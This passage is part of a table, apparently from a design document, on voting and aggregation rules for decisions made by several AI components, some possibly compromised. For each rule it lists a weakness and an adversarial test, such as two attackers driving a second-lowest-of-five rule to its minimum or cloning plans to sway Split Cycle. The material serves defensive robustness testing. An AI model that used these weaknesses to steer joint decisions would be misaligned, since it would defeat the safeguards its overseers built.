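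| One of several plans, one of them dangerous | A compromised component | A high quota for the dangerous plan and a safe default | The default may win too often | Try to force the dangerous plan, then to block it when it is right |
| One of several plans | Whoever writes the list or sets the order | Split Cycle on full rankings | Similar plans that some components do not rank together | Add a version of each plan and change the order |
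| A single number | A component with its own preference | Median | Preferences with two peaks, or a majority that wants a different result | Set each report to both ends of the range |
| A single number, where too high is dangerous | A compromised component | Second-lowest of five reports | Two attackers can push the result down to the minimum | Set one report, then two, to each end |
| Several linked numbers | A component with its own preference | Median of chosen quantities, with the rest calculated | Components that care about a calculated quantity, and whoever chooses the quantities | Change which quantities the company calculates |
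| A written answer | A persuasive or compromised component | A synthesiser for the text and a sealed vote for the decision | False or missing content in the text | Search for misleading reports and swap in an adversary |
| Any decision on an open service | An owner with many identities | Verified owners, with one vote for each distinct model | Different models that err together | Add copies and measure shared errors |
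| Several steps towards a shared target | None | Adopt one component's whole action, then plan again | Wrong models of how actions work, or a later compromise | Simulate to the last step, choosing a different component each time |
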